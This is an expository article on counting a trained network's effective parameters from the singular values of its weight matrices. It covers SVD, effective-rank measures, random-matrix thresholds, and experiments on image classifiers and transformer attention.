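# Counting a trained network's effective parameters from the singular values of its weight matrices

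## How a weight matrix yields a count of parameters

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing a list of numbers, called a vector, through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the vector using weight matrices, which are tables of numbers learned in training. These numbers make up most of the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. A trained network may not use everything it stores. Its effective parameters are the independent adjustable quantities that it does use. Their number matters to research on why networks with more parameters than training examples still predict well on new data, how far engineers can compress a model, and how much there is inside a model to explain.

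A common way to estimate a weight matrix's effective parameters is to use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the matrix into simple components and ranks them by strength. If a few components are strong and the rest have strength zero, the matrix holds far fewer independent quantities than it has entries, and a short formula gives their number. In most trained networks, though, the strengths decrease smoothly, with no gap between used and unused components. Some researchers therefore count only the components that are stronger than a random matrix would produce, while others doubt that there is any cut-off. Another approach counts parameters by their effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

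### Splitting a matrix into components

A weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns maps a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers to a vector $Wx$ of $m$ numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. The map is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. Layers often also add a constant vector, the bias. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) absorb the bias into the matrix by appending a constant 1 to every input, then decompose the enlarged matrices of a language model. The decomposition does not cover the nonlinear functions between a network's linear maps.

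Every real matrix has an SVD:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$$

Each term is a matrix of rank one. It has an input direction $v_i$ (the right singular vector), an output direction $u_i$ (the left singular vector) and a strength $\sigma_i$ (the singular value), which is never negative. The singular vectors all have length one. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. When $W$ is applied to a vector $x$, each term outputs $u_i$ multiplied by $\sigma_i$ and by the amount of $x$ that lies along $v_i$, and $Wx$ is the sum of these outputs. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial, compares each term to a neuron without its nonlinearity. The full list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum of the matrix, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank.

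A 2×2 case is small enough to do by hand. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared singular values of $W$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, the factors by which it stretches vectors whose direction it leaves alone. It sends $(1, 1)$ to $(45, 45)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(5, -5)$, so the eigenvalues are 45 and 5 and the singular values are $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The input directions are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Applying $W$ to each and dividing by its singular value gives the output directions, $(1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$ and $(3, -1)/\sqrt{10}$. Multiplied out, the two components are

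$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The stronger component responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the weaker one only to their difference. Neither fact is easy to see in the original table.

By the Eckart–Young theorem, the sum of the $k$ strongest components is at least as close to $W$ as any other matrix of rank $k$ or less, whether distance is measured by the Frobenius norm or the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it gives an error of $\sqrt{\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$. The spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length one, and it gives an error of $\sigma_{k+1}$. In the example, keeping only the stronger component gives an error of 2.24 by either norm. Blanking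 the top row of $W$ also leaves a matrix of rank one, but the error is 3.

To prove this for the spectral norm, let $B$ be any matrix of rank at most $k$. The first $k+1$ input directions of $W$ span a space of $k+1$ dimensions. Since the rank of $B$ is smaller than that, $B$ sends some unit vector in the space to zero, and $W - B$ maps that vector to the same output as $W$ does. $W$ multiplies the length of every vector in the space by at least $\sigma_{k+1}$, so the error is at least $\sigma_{k+1}$ for any choice of $B$.

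"Best" here means closest to the original matrix in its entries. A layer's real inputs are not spread evenly across all directions, so the smallest change to the matrix may not produce the smallest change in its output. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, treats the output error on real inputs as the quantity that matters in practice, and plain truncation of the SVD does not minimise it.

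### From rank to free parameters

How many numbers can one choose freely in an $m \times n$ matrix of rank $r$? *Sample Complexity of Power System State Estimation using Matrix Completion* (2019) finds the answer by counting through the SVD. An output direction has $m$ coordinates but loses one degree of freedom because its length must be one. It loses another for each earlier output direction to which it must stand at right angles, which costs $0 + 1 + \dots + (r-1) = r(r-1)/2$ over the whole set. The output directions therefore contribute $r(m-1) - r(r-1)/2$ free numbers, the input directions $r(n-1) - r(r-1)/2$, and the singular values $r$. The total is

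$$r(m + n - r).$$

*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008), on restoring a matrix from a sample of its entries, uses the formula for square matrices, $(2n - r)r$. Geometrically, the matrices of rank $r$ form a smooth curved surface inside the $mn$-dimensional space of all $m \times n$ matrices. *Rank-Optimal Sample Complexity of Riemannian Gauss-Newton for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2026) gives the dimension of this surface as $r(m+n-r)$, which is the number of independent ways to change a rank-$r$ matrix slightly while keeping its rank. The count is 3 for a 2×2 matrix of rank one, such as the stronger component in the worked example, where any three entries determine the fourth.

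Engineers tend to use a larger count, $r(m+n)$, because they store a rank-$r$ matrix as the product of an $m \times r$ matrix and an $r \times n$ matrix. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) gives this count for compressed language models. It exceeds the number of free parameters by $r^2$, because inserting any invertible $r \times r$ matrix and its inverse between the factors leaves the product unchanged. Factoring a 1,000×1,000 matrix saves space only below rank 500. At rank 500, the factors contain a million numbers, as many as the original matrix, but only 750,000 free parameters.

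Statisticians have a third count, for matrices that someone has estimated from noisy data. *Computing the degrees of freedom of rank-regularized estimators and cousins* (2019) takes a noisy matrix, keeps its $K$ strongest components and asks how far the result follows the noise. For $K$ below full rank the answer is the expected value of

$$K(m + n - K) + 2\sum_{i \le K}\ \sum_{j > K} \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_j^2}.$$

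The extra sum arises because noise also tilts the singular vectors. Its size depends on the gap between the kept and dropped singular values. In the worked example, the squared singular values are 45 and 5, so the sum adds $2 \times 5/40 = 0.25$ to the 3 free parameters. If the squares were 26 and 24, it would add 24, even though the matrix has only four entries. When a spectrum has no gap, $r(m+n-r)$ can badly understate how much fitting went into choosing the components.

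### The matrices of a transformer

Most of the networks in this dispute are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) by a vector, which successive layers read and add to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the matrices involved. An attention layer moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the query and key matrices together determine which tokens the head draws on, the value matrix extracts the information to be moved, and the attention-output matrix writes it into the receiving token's vector. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the attention layer. Its up-projection matrix maps the token's vector to a longer one, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function then acts on every entry, and the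 down-projection matrix maps the result back to the original length. Models such as Qwen3 and Gemma3, which Xu examines, also have an MLP matrix called the gate.

There is no nonlinear function between a head's value matrix and its output matrix, so their product is a single linear map. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, a token's vector typically has 768 entries and a head works with 64. The value matrix reduces the 768 entries to 64 numbers, and the output matrix uses those numbers to mix its 64 columns, so the product has rank at most 64. The product is a 768×768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but at least 704 of its 768 singular values are exactly zero.

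The formula gives $64 \times (768 + 768 - 64) = 94{,}208$ free parameters. The two matrices store 98,304 numbers, and the difference of 4,096 is the $64^2$ redundancy in any factorization with inner dimension 64. The same ceiling applies to the query–key product, but not to the stacked value matrices of all twelve heads, which form another 768×768 matrix that can have full rank. Anyone comparing published spectra needs to know which of these matrices each spectrum comes from.

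Here the network's designers fixed the rank before training, so the count is not in dispute. The individual stored matrices, however, will almost always have full rank after training, and $r(m+n-r)$ then just returns the number of entries. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) points out that among matrices whose entries can be any real numbers, those short of full rank form a set of measure zero. A matrix therefore falls into that set only by an exact coincidence or by construction. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) also describes rank as ill-posed, because a tiny change in the matrix can alter it.

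### Measures of effective rank

Researchers have proposed many substitutes for exact rank that give little or no weight to weak components, and Thibeault and colleagues list seven. Four of the measures below are on that list or are similar to one that is, and the participation ratio comes from physics and neuroscience.

The simplest is a *fixed threshold*. Choose a fraction $\tau$ and count the singular values at or above that fraction of the largest:

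$$\#\{\, i : \sigma_i \ge \tau\sigma_1 \,\}.$$

Matlab does something similar by default, with a cut-off so low that it removes only rounding error. Other cut-offs come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a large random matrix.

The *share of squared singular values retained* follows from the best-approximation theorem. For a target share $q$, it is the smallest $k$ for which

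$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2} \ge q.$$

A share of 90% still allows a sizeable error, because the discarded components can hold a tenth of the squared total. The Frobenius error can then be $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the matrix's Frobenius norm. The choice of $q$ is subjective. Thibeault and colleagues use 90%, and Xu uses 95% and 99%.

*Stable rank* needs no such choice:

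$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and small perturbations of the matrix barely change it. Its use as a parameter count goes back to *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018), which called the sum of the layers' stable ranks "a natural measure of their true parameter count". The paper's reason was a bound on the number of singular values that meet a fixed threshold. Each singular value of at least $\tau\sigma_1$ contributes at least $\tau^2\sigma_1^2$ to the sum of squares, so there are at most as many of them as the stable rank divided by $\tau^2$. This bound is loose when $\tau$ is small. At $\tau = 0.1$, it is 100 times the stable rank.

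The *entropy effective rank* treats the singular values as shares of a whole, $p_i = \sigma_i / (\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_r)$, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The result is the number of equally strong components that would be as evenly spread as the actual ones. The *participation ratio* has the same purpose and a different form:

$$\frac{(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2)^2}{\sigma_1^4 + \dots + \sigma_r^4}.$$

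*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses both measures to study how varied the output of language models is, notes that entropy is more sensitive to the tail, the small values at the end of the list. Papers also differ in how they compute the entropy. Andriianov and colleagues use the singular values themselves. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses eigenvalues, which for $W^\top W$ are the squares of the singular values of $W$, and squaring makes the weak components count for much less. When both measures start from the same shares, the participation ratio is never larger than the entropy-based count. The literature calls all of these quantities "effective rank", so a figure is hard to interpret without its formula.

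None of the measures behaves quite like a count. Ipsen and Saibaba show that deleting a column from a matrix can raise its stable rank, though it can never raise the exact rank. If a matrix has 50 components of strength 1, adding one of strength 10 raises the exact rank from 50 to 51. The stable rank drops from 50 to 1.5, because it measures every component relative to the strongest one, and the participation ratio drops to 2.2. The entropy effective rank falls only to about 41.

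Andriianov and colleagues preferred the entropy measure because of this weakness, and they also had a practical reason. When they cut a language model's matrices down to their entropy effective ranks, the model kept its quality, but its quality fell sharply when they cut further. However, they had trained this model with a rule that pushes small singular values towards zero, which should make a boundary easier to find. They also left the token embeddings and output layer uncompressed, because cutting these even to their entropy effective ranks did serious damage. Xu's results on ordinary models do not settle the choice either. The best formula for predicting how much accuracy a model would lose under compression used the entropy measure for one compression method and stable rank for another. For plain truncation of the SVD, the best formula used neither, and its predictions were poor.

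### Two spectra

How much the choice of measure matters depends on the shape of the spectrum. For example, one 1,000×1,000 matrix might have 50 equal singular values and 950 zeros. In another, the singular values might decline slowly, the $i$-th being $1/\sqrt{i}$, so that the hundredth is a tenth of the first and the thousandth is about 3% of it. The table substitutes each measure for $r$ in $r(2{,}000 - r)$, the number of free parameters in a rank-$r$ matrix of this size.

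| Measure | Flat spectrum: components | Flat spectrum: parameters | Declining spectrum: components | Declining spectrum: parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 50 | 97,500 | 7.5 | about 14,900 |
| Participation ratio | 50 | 97,500 | 34 | about 67,000 |
| Threshold at a tenth of the largest | 50 | 97,500 | 100 | 190,000 |
| 90% share of squares | 45 | 87,975 | 473 | 722,271 |
| Entropy effective rank | 50 | 97,500 | 787 | about 955,000 |
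| Exact rank | 50 | 97,500 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

For the flat spectrum, every measure gives 50 except the 90% threshold, which gives 45 because 45 of the 50 equal components hold 90% of the total. Raising the threshold to 99% brings the count to 50. The matrix has a million entries and 97,500 free parameters.

For the declining spectrum, the parameter counts range from about 14,000, if one rounds the stable rank down to seven components, to a million. The squares of the singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows very slowly, to about 7.49 after a thousand terms. That sum is the stable rank, since the largest singular value is 1. The ten strongest components hold 39% of it, and the weakest 500 still hold 9%, so small changes in method can change the count a lot. Raising the required share of the sum from 90% to 95% increases the number of components from 473 to 688, and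 99% requires 928. Computing the entropy from the squared singular values reduces the number of components from 787 to about 180 and the estimate by more than 600,000 parameters. If the 473 components of the 90% share came from a noisy matrix with this spectrum, the statisticians' correction would add more than 400,000 to their 722,271 parameters, and the total would exceed the number of entries in the matrix.

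The gap between the measures also grows with the size of the matrix, so one can't correct for it with a constant factor. Under the same rule, a 10,000×10,000 matrix has a stable rank of 9.8, up from 7.5, while the number of components in a 90% share rises nearly eightfold, from 473 to about 3,760.

The declining spectrum was made up to keep the arithmetic easy, but the spectra of trained matrices are closer to it than to the flat one. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* plots the spectrum of a 1,024×768 matrix from a transformer. A few singular values dominate and the rest are small, but the exact rank is the full 768. It describes the matrix as "approximately singular" well before the end of the list of singular values, but gives no rule for where to place the cutoff. Every formula in the table is a legitimate summary of such a list, but none accounts for the inputs the layer receives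 or what the rest of the network does with its output. The formulas therefore leave open which of these counts, if any, is the number of parameters the trained network uses.

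## The view that a few large singular values hold what was learned

The usual measures of effective rank give a high count even for an untrained matrix, for which a sensible count of learned parameters would be zero. For example, the down-projection of an MLP in a small transformer can be a 768×3,072 matrix. If its entries are independent random numbers, its stable rank is about 341. With that rank, the formula $r(m+n-r)$ gives 1.2 million free parameters, about half the number the matrix stores.

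Networks start training from random weights, so one remedy is to compare the trained spectrum with the one that random matrix theory predicts for purely random weights. The singular values that fit the prediction form the bulk, and those beyond it are outliers. If the bulk holds nothing the network learned, the effective parameters are those of the outliers. Ten outliers in the matrix above would give 38,300 effective parameters out of 2.36 million.

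### The spectrum of a random matrix

Take a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m \le n$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. As the matrix grows while keeping its shape, the histogram of its singular values approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. The density is

$$p(\sigma) = \frac{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 - \sigma^2)(\sigma^2 - \sigma_-^2)}}{\pi\, m\, s^2\, \sigma}, \qquad \sigma_\pm = s\left(\sqrt{n} \pm \sqrt{m}\right),$$

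between the edges $\sigma_-$ and $\sigma_+$, and zero outside them. Apart from the matrix's shape, only the standard deviation matters: uniform random numbers give the same spectrum as normally distributed ones.

Suppose the entries of the 768×3,072 matrix have standard deviation 0.02. The square roots of its dimensions are about 27.7 and 55.4, so the lower edge is $0.02 \times (55.4 - 27.7) \approx 0.55$ and the upper edge is $0.02 \times (55.4 + 27.7) \approx 1.66$. All 768 singular values should lie between these edges, apart from tiny fluctuations. For a square matrix the lower edge is zero, so very small singular values are normal before any training.

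Real networks match the law closely before training. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) plots the singular values of an untrained 768×768 weight matrix, and they follow the predicted curve. In a trained key matrix from Pythia, a family of open language models, some singular values lie beyond the edge of that curve.

### How a learned component leaves the bulk

The simplest model of training treats the final matrix as a sum of the original noise and a few learned components. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what such a sum does to the spectrum of a large matrix. A learned component produces an outlier only if its strength $\theta$ exceeds a critical value,

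$$\theta_c = s\,(mn)^{1/4},$$

and the outlier then appears at

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{(\theta^2 + m s^2)(\theta^2 + n s^2)}}{\theta}.$$

The critical value comes from an equation for the outlier's position. The singular values of the noise determine a function $D(z)$ for every position $z$ above the bulk, and a component of strength $\theta$ produces an outlier where $D(z) = 1/\theta^2$. The function decreases with distance from the bulk, so it is largest at the edge. If a component is so weak that $1/\theta^2$ exceeds this largest value, the equation has no solution and no singular value leaves the bulk.

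In the example, the critical strength is 0.78, less than half the upper edge of 1.66. A component of strength 1.0 therefore appears as an outlier, but its observed singular value is 1.71 because the noise adds to it. The noise also tilts its singular vectors. The last two columns of the table give the squared cosine of the angle between each observed singular vector and the true direction, which is 100% when the two align and 0% when they are at right angles.

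| True strength | Observed singular value | Output direction recovered | Input direction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none outside the bulk | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 1.71 | 48% | 28% |
| 2.0 | 2.37 | 91% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 4.19 | 98% | 93% |

These figures are limits for very large matrices, but they are also accurate at modest sizes. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) added two known components to random matrices as small as 100×200. The measured recovery of the output directions was within 0.001 of the prediction. The theory assumes that the learned components are few and that their directions are unrelated to the noise.

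Below the critical strength, the leading singular vectors show no trace of the learned component, but the component is still in the matrix. If its strength is 0.7, applying the matrix to its true input direction gives an output of 0.7 along its true output direction, with a typical error of only 0.02 from the noise. A later layer that reads along that direction would receive the signal almost undisturbed. An SVD misses the component because there are so many possible directions that the noise makes the matrix stretch some of them more. A matrix may therefore have learned something even if its spectrum has no outliers.

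### Tests of randomness on image classifiers

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) made a detailed case for the view in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and also examined AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, older networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection. Their main example was a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each. After training, most singular values in its second hidden layer still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve, and some larger ones lay beyond it. This alone is modest evidence, because they fitted the curve to the trained spectrum and gave it an extra free parameter.

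They therefore added tests that depend less on the overall shape of the spectrum. One concerns the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix the values repel each other, so near-ties are rare. Once the spectrum is rescaled to make the average gap one, a gap of size $g$ should have density

$$\frac{\pi g}{2}\, e^{-\pi g^2/4},$$

a formula known as the Wigner surmise. Independent values would instead have gaps with density $e^{-g}$, and tiny gaps would be the most common. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow tested 22 layers and could not reject the surmise in any of them (the lowest p-value was 0.16). Over longer stretches of the spectrum, too, the number of singular values varied about as little as the theory predicts. But a very wide class of matrices has these gap statistics. That makes the test easy to apply, and it also makes a pass weak evidence that training left the weights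 alone.

The singular vectors give more specific information. In a random matrix, the entries of each unit-length singular vector approximately follow the Porter–Thomas distribution, a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of entries. In most of the trained layers, vectors with small and middling singular values passed a test for this distribution, and those with the largest failed. The vectors with the smallest singular values also failed in one convolutional layer, but Thamm and colleagues considered its rank-300 matrix too small for a reliable result. *Small Singular Values Matter* also found clear departures from randomness among the smallest singular values in pretrained transformers.

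Thamm and colleagues describe a case in which all these tests would mislead. If a network learns to imitate another whose weights are random, and ends with exactly the same weights, it has learned every parameter, but its matrices look completely random. The tests can locate learning only if the thing to be learned has a simple structure. Thamm and colleagues argue that this is true of image classification, but leave open how far it holds for other tasks.

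The physicists' own experiments raised a second problem. They rescaled the output of the 512-neuron network so that its weights hardly moved during training, a regime called lazy learning. The network still classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training. The spectrum of its second hidden layer was almost unchanged, and all the singular vectors looked random. But when they restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%. So the layer had learned something that mattered for accuracy, even though this could not be seen in its spectrum or singular vectors.

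To address this, they subtracted the initial weights from the trained weights and analysed the difference. Most of the difference matrix's singular vectors again looked random, with signs of learning among its largest singular values. This supports the idea that learning is concentrated in a few components, at least for these networks. However, the method requires a copy of the initial weights. The bulk of the difference matrix's singular values also did not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the law's standard edge can't be used as the cutoff between random and learned components.

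### Networks trained on wrong labels

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) tested the view in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* by training networks on CIFAR-10 with none, 40% or all of the labels shuffled. They trained until the networks reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. When all the labels are shuffled, there is no rule to find, so a network can only memorise them.

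In a network trained on correct labels, the singular vectors of the first hidden layer stopped looking random at a singular value of about 2.3, and the fitted bulk ended at about 2. The two criteria thus gave nearly the same boundary between random and learned components, with 14.3% of the components on the learned side.

The physicists then set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measured accuracy as they went. In one convolutional layer of a network trained on correct labels, they could remove about 90% of the singular values before accuracy on the training images dropped sharply. When the network was trained on fully shuffled labels, accuracy dropped after they removed only 30%, so memorising took up far more of the spectrum than learning the rule. Accuracy on new images depended only on the largest singular values, in the small networks and in AlexNet and VGG19.

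For networks trained on 40% wrong labels, removing the smallest singular values, about 90% of the total, raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%. Staats and colleagues got further gains by also shrinking the outliers to their estimated true strengths, which reverses the calculation in the table above (an observed 1.71 becomes 1.0). The best improvement was about 6%. These gains would be expected if the large singular values hold the rule and the rest hold memorised mistakes and noise.

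The same experiment also weakens the view. The intermediate singular values stored the wrong labels even though their singular vectors passed the test for randomness, so these components held learned information, though it was useless for new images. A count of outliers may therefore be closer to the number of parameters that support generalization than to the number the network uses. The boundary also depended on when training stopped. When Staats and colleagues trained for much longer than the networks needed to fit their labels, removing singular values did not help at any level of label noise, and accuracy began to drop earlier. They concluded that information and noise had mixed in the spectrum. Filtering did not improve VGG19's performance on test images, and they had not altered its training labels.

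### Where to set the cut

Getting a parameter count from this view requires a threshold for which singular values count as large, and people often choose it by eye. *ScreeNOT*, a paper on choosing thresholds, describes how practitioners plot the ordered singular values and look for an "elbow". Several explicit rules from random matrix theory can be used instead. For four of these rules, the table shows the weakest learned component that each would keep in the 768×3,072 matrix.

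| Rule | Cut | Weakest learned component that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Marchenko–Pastur edge | 1.663 | 0.78 |
| Edge plus a 10% allowance for chance | 1.664 | 0.82 |
| Gavish and Donoho's optimal threshold | 1.95 | 1.44 |
| Universal threshold, $2.02\, s\sqrt{n}$ | 2.24 | 1.83 |

The plain edge is exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite random matrix, the largest singular value fluctuates slightly around the edge, following the Tracy–Widom distribution. The second rule raises the cut until the largest singular value of a random matrix would exceed it only 10% of the time. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) also recommends allowing for these fluctuations, and uses a randomized copy of the trained matrix as the baseline. For matrices of this size, allowing for the fluctuations barely changes the cut.

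Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, had a different aim: to recover the learned part as accurately as possible. Let a component have true strength $\theta$ and observed singular value $\sigma$, and let $c_u$ and $c_v$ be the cosines of the angles by which noise has tilted its two singular vectors. Dropping the component costs a squared error of $\theta^2$. Keeping it costs

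$$\theta^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\theta\sigma c_u c_v,$$

so it is worth keeping only if $\sigma < 2\theta c_u c_v$. Near the edge the cosines are small and the condition fails. In the example, a component of strength 1.0 gives an error of 1 if dropped and about 2.7 if kept, even though it is a genuine outlier.

For a square matrix, the optimal cut is $(4/\sqrt{3})\,s\sqrt{n}$, or about $2.31\,s\sqrt{n}$, which is above the edge of $2s\sqrt{n}$. If the noise level is unknown, Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value and cut at 2.858 times that median. Sourav Chatterjee's earlier universal threshold ignores the matrix's shape, and they find that its worst-case error for square matrices is about 1.4 times that of their rule.

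The optimal threshold suits cleaning or compressing a matrix, but it is too strict for counting what a network has learned because it excludes components that are detectable but blurred. Nishikawa and colleagues prefer the edge with an allowance for chance, because the optimal threshold may let random components through in matrices of finite size. That concern applies more to the edge without that allowance, since Gavish and Donoho's optimal threshold is 15–20% above the edge for most matrix shapes, far beyond the usual fluctuations in a matrix of this size.

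In practice, estimating the noise level matters more than this allowance. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of estimating it. One matches the middle of the observed spectrum to the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the other smooths the whole histogram before fitting the curve. In the first layer of a small network trained on handwritten digits, the two methods gave 51 and 47 outliers among 1,024 singular values. For the same layer trained on CIFAR-10, where the law fitted less well, they gave 226 and 260. In a large layer of AlexNet, both gave ten or eleven outliers among 4,096 values.

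To choose between the methods, Nishikawa and colleagues used the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi to estimate how well the kept singular vectors match those of the learned part. As they varied the number of components kept, this score correlated with test accuracy at between 0.85 and 0.93. The two methods scored almost the same, and compressing a network with either gave 76.3% accuracy. Calculating the score requires assuming that the matrix is noise plus a few learned components, so the score can't test that assumption. They also used networks for which Thamm and colleagues had rejected the main rival description, a power law for the large singular values.

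The threshold that separates learned singular values from random ones must be set differently for a product of matrices than for a single matrix. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* simulated the query–key product of an untrained attention head and found random singular values beyond the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur edge. Using that edge as the threshold for the product would count some of these random values as learned.

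### Outliers in transformer attention

The picture from image classifiers may not carry over to language models. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outliers among the singular values of the attention matrices in 11 pretrained transformers. In LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the average query matrix had 1,519 outliers among its 4,096 singular values, and they accounted for 88% of the sum of the squared singular values. By the formula for free parameters, 1,519 components amount to about 10.1 million parameters, out of 16.8 million in the full matrix. If the count is right, what the matrix has learned is not confined to a few components.

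However, this count is probably much too high. Dewage and colleagues warn that their noise estimate is inexact and their threshold only approximate, because trained weights are not independent Gaussian numbers and their spectra may be heavy-tailed, with more large singular values than the law predicts. For a square matrix, they estimate the noise variance as half the median squared singular value. Under the standard formula for the edge, this puts the cut at twice the median squared value, but the edge of a random square matrix is at about 6.1 times the median. A purely random 4,096×4,096 matrix would therefore have about 1,290 "outliers" holding 72% of the sum of squares, compared with 1,392 holding 79% in the value matrices of LLaMA-2-7B. Trained attention matrices do differ from random ones, but by less than it appears from the raw counts.

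Training may also change the bulk. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) describes both a deformed bulk and isolated outliers in trained attention layers, and calls the origin of both poorly understood. If training reshapes the bulk, a curve fitted to it no longer measures the original noise.

Dewage and colleagues also removed components to see which ones mattered. Setting all the outliers in Mistral-7B's attention matrices to zero reduced its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, from 81.4% to 25.6%, about chance level. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing as many randomly chosen bulk values as there were outliers reduced the score only from 76.0% to 71.0%. The comparison is uneven, since the models differ and the outliers hold most of the sum of squares. Removing the bulk values also lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score on MMLU,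 a broad set of exam questions, by 13 points. The value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, which several attention heads share, fit the view worst. Removing about 219 bulk values per layer from them reduced its MMLU score from 66.0% to 25.4%, no better than chance.

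## The view that the spectrum declines smoothly and has no cut-off

Counting outliers requires an edge between them and the bulk of the singular values. In trained language models that edge is hard to place, and removing values from below it can still ruin a model. Some researchers conclude that well-trained matrices have no such edge. On this view the singular values decline smoothly, and the number counted as "large" depends mostly on the chosen threshold. The rate of decline would then better describe what a network uses than the number of outliers would.

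### How the count depends on the threshold

Suppose the $i$-th singular value of a matrix is $i^{-g}$, a power law. It is at least as large as a threshold $t$ when

$$i^{-g} \ge t, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad i \le t^{-1/g},$$

so the count is $t^{-1/g}$. If the $i$-th singular value is instead $e^{-ci}$, an exponential decline, the condition becomes $i \le \ln(1/t)/c$, and the count is $\ln(1/t)/c$. Lowering the threshold tenfold multiplies the power-law count by $10^{1/g}$, but only adds $2.3/c$ components to the exponential one.

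| Spectrum | Count at $t = 0.1$ | Count at $t = 0.01$ | Count at $t = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 values of 1, then zeros | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Exponential, $c = 0.05$ | 46 | 92 | 138 |
| Power law, $g = 2$ | 3 | 10 | 31 |
| Power law, $g = 1$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power law, $g = 1/2$ | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row continues the made-up spectrum $1/\sqrt{i}$ from the first section. A real matrix has far fewer than a million singular values, so the count stops at full rank. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix with $g = 1$, the three thresholds give 19,900, 190,000 and 1,000,000 free parameters.

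An exponential spectrum still has a natural scale. With $c = 0.05$, the strength falls by a factor of $e$ every 20 components, so a badly chosen threshold changes the count by a few dozen. A power law has no such scale. Lowering the threshold tenfold multiplies the count by the same factor wherever one starts, so no threshold stands out. Anyone who knows $g$ can compute the count for any threshold, but a single count means little without its threshold.

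### The spectrum of one attention head

In 2022 two interpretability researchers plotted the spectrum of an attention head in GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model. They used the product of the head's value and output matrices, a 1,024×1,024 matrix with at most 64 nonzero singular values. The first few values drop steeply, and the rest decline almost exponentially, to about 0.6 at the 64th. The researchers took this slow decline as some evidence that the head uses most of the space available to it. Other heads had very similar spectra, while the spectra of the MLP matrices looked more like power laws.

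The researchers' original plot misled readers because it had a logarithmic axis and included the singular values beyond the 64th, which are zero apart from rounding error. The drop to these values was so large that the first 64 looked level. One reader concluded that nearly all the values were about 10 or about 0, so that the matrix roughly copied a 64-dimensional part of its input and discarded the rest. When the researchers replotted only the first 64 values, the decline became visible.

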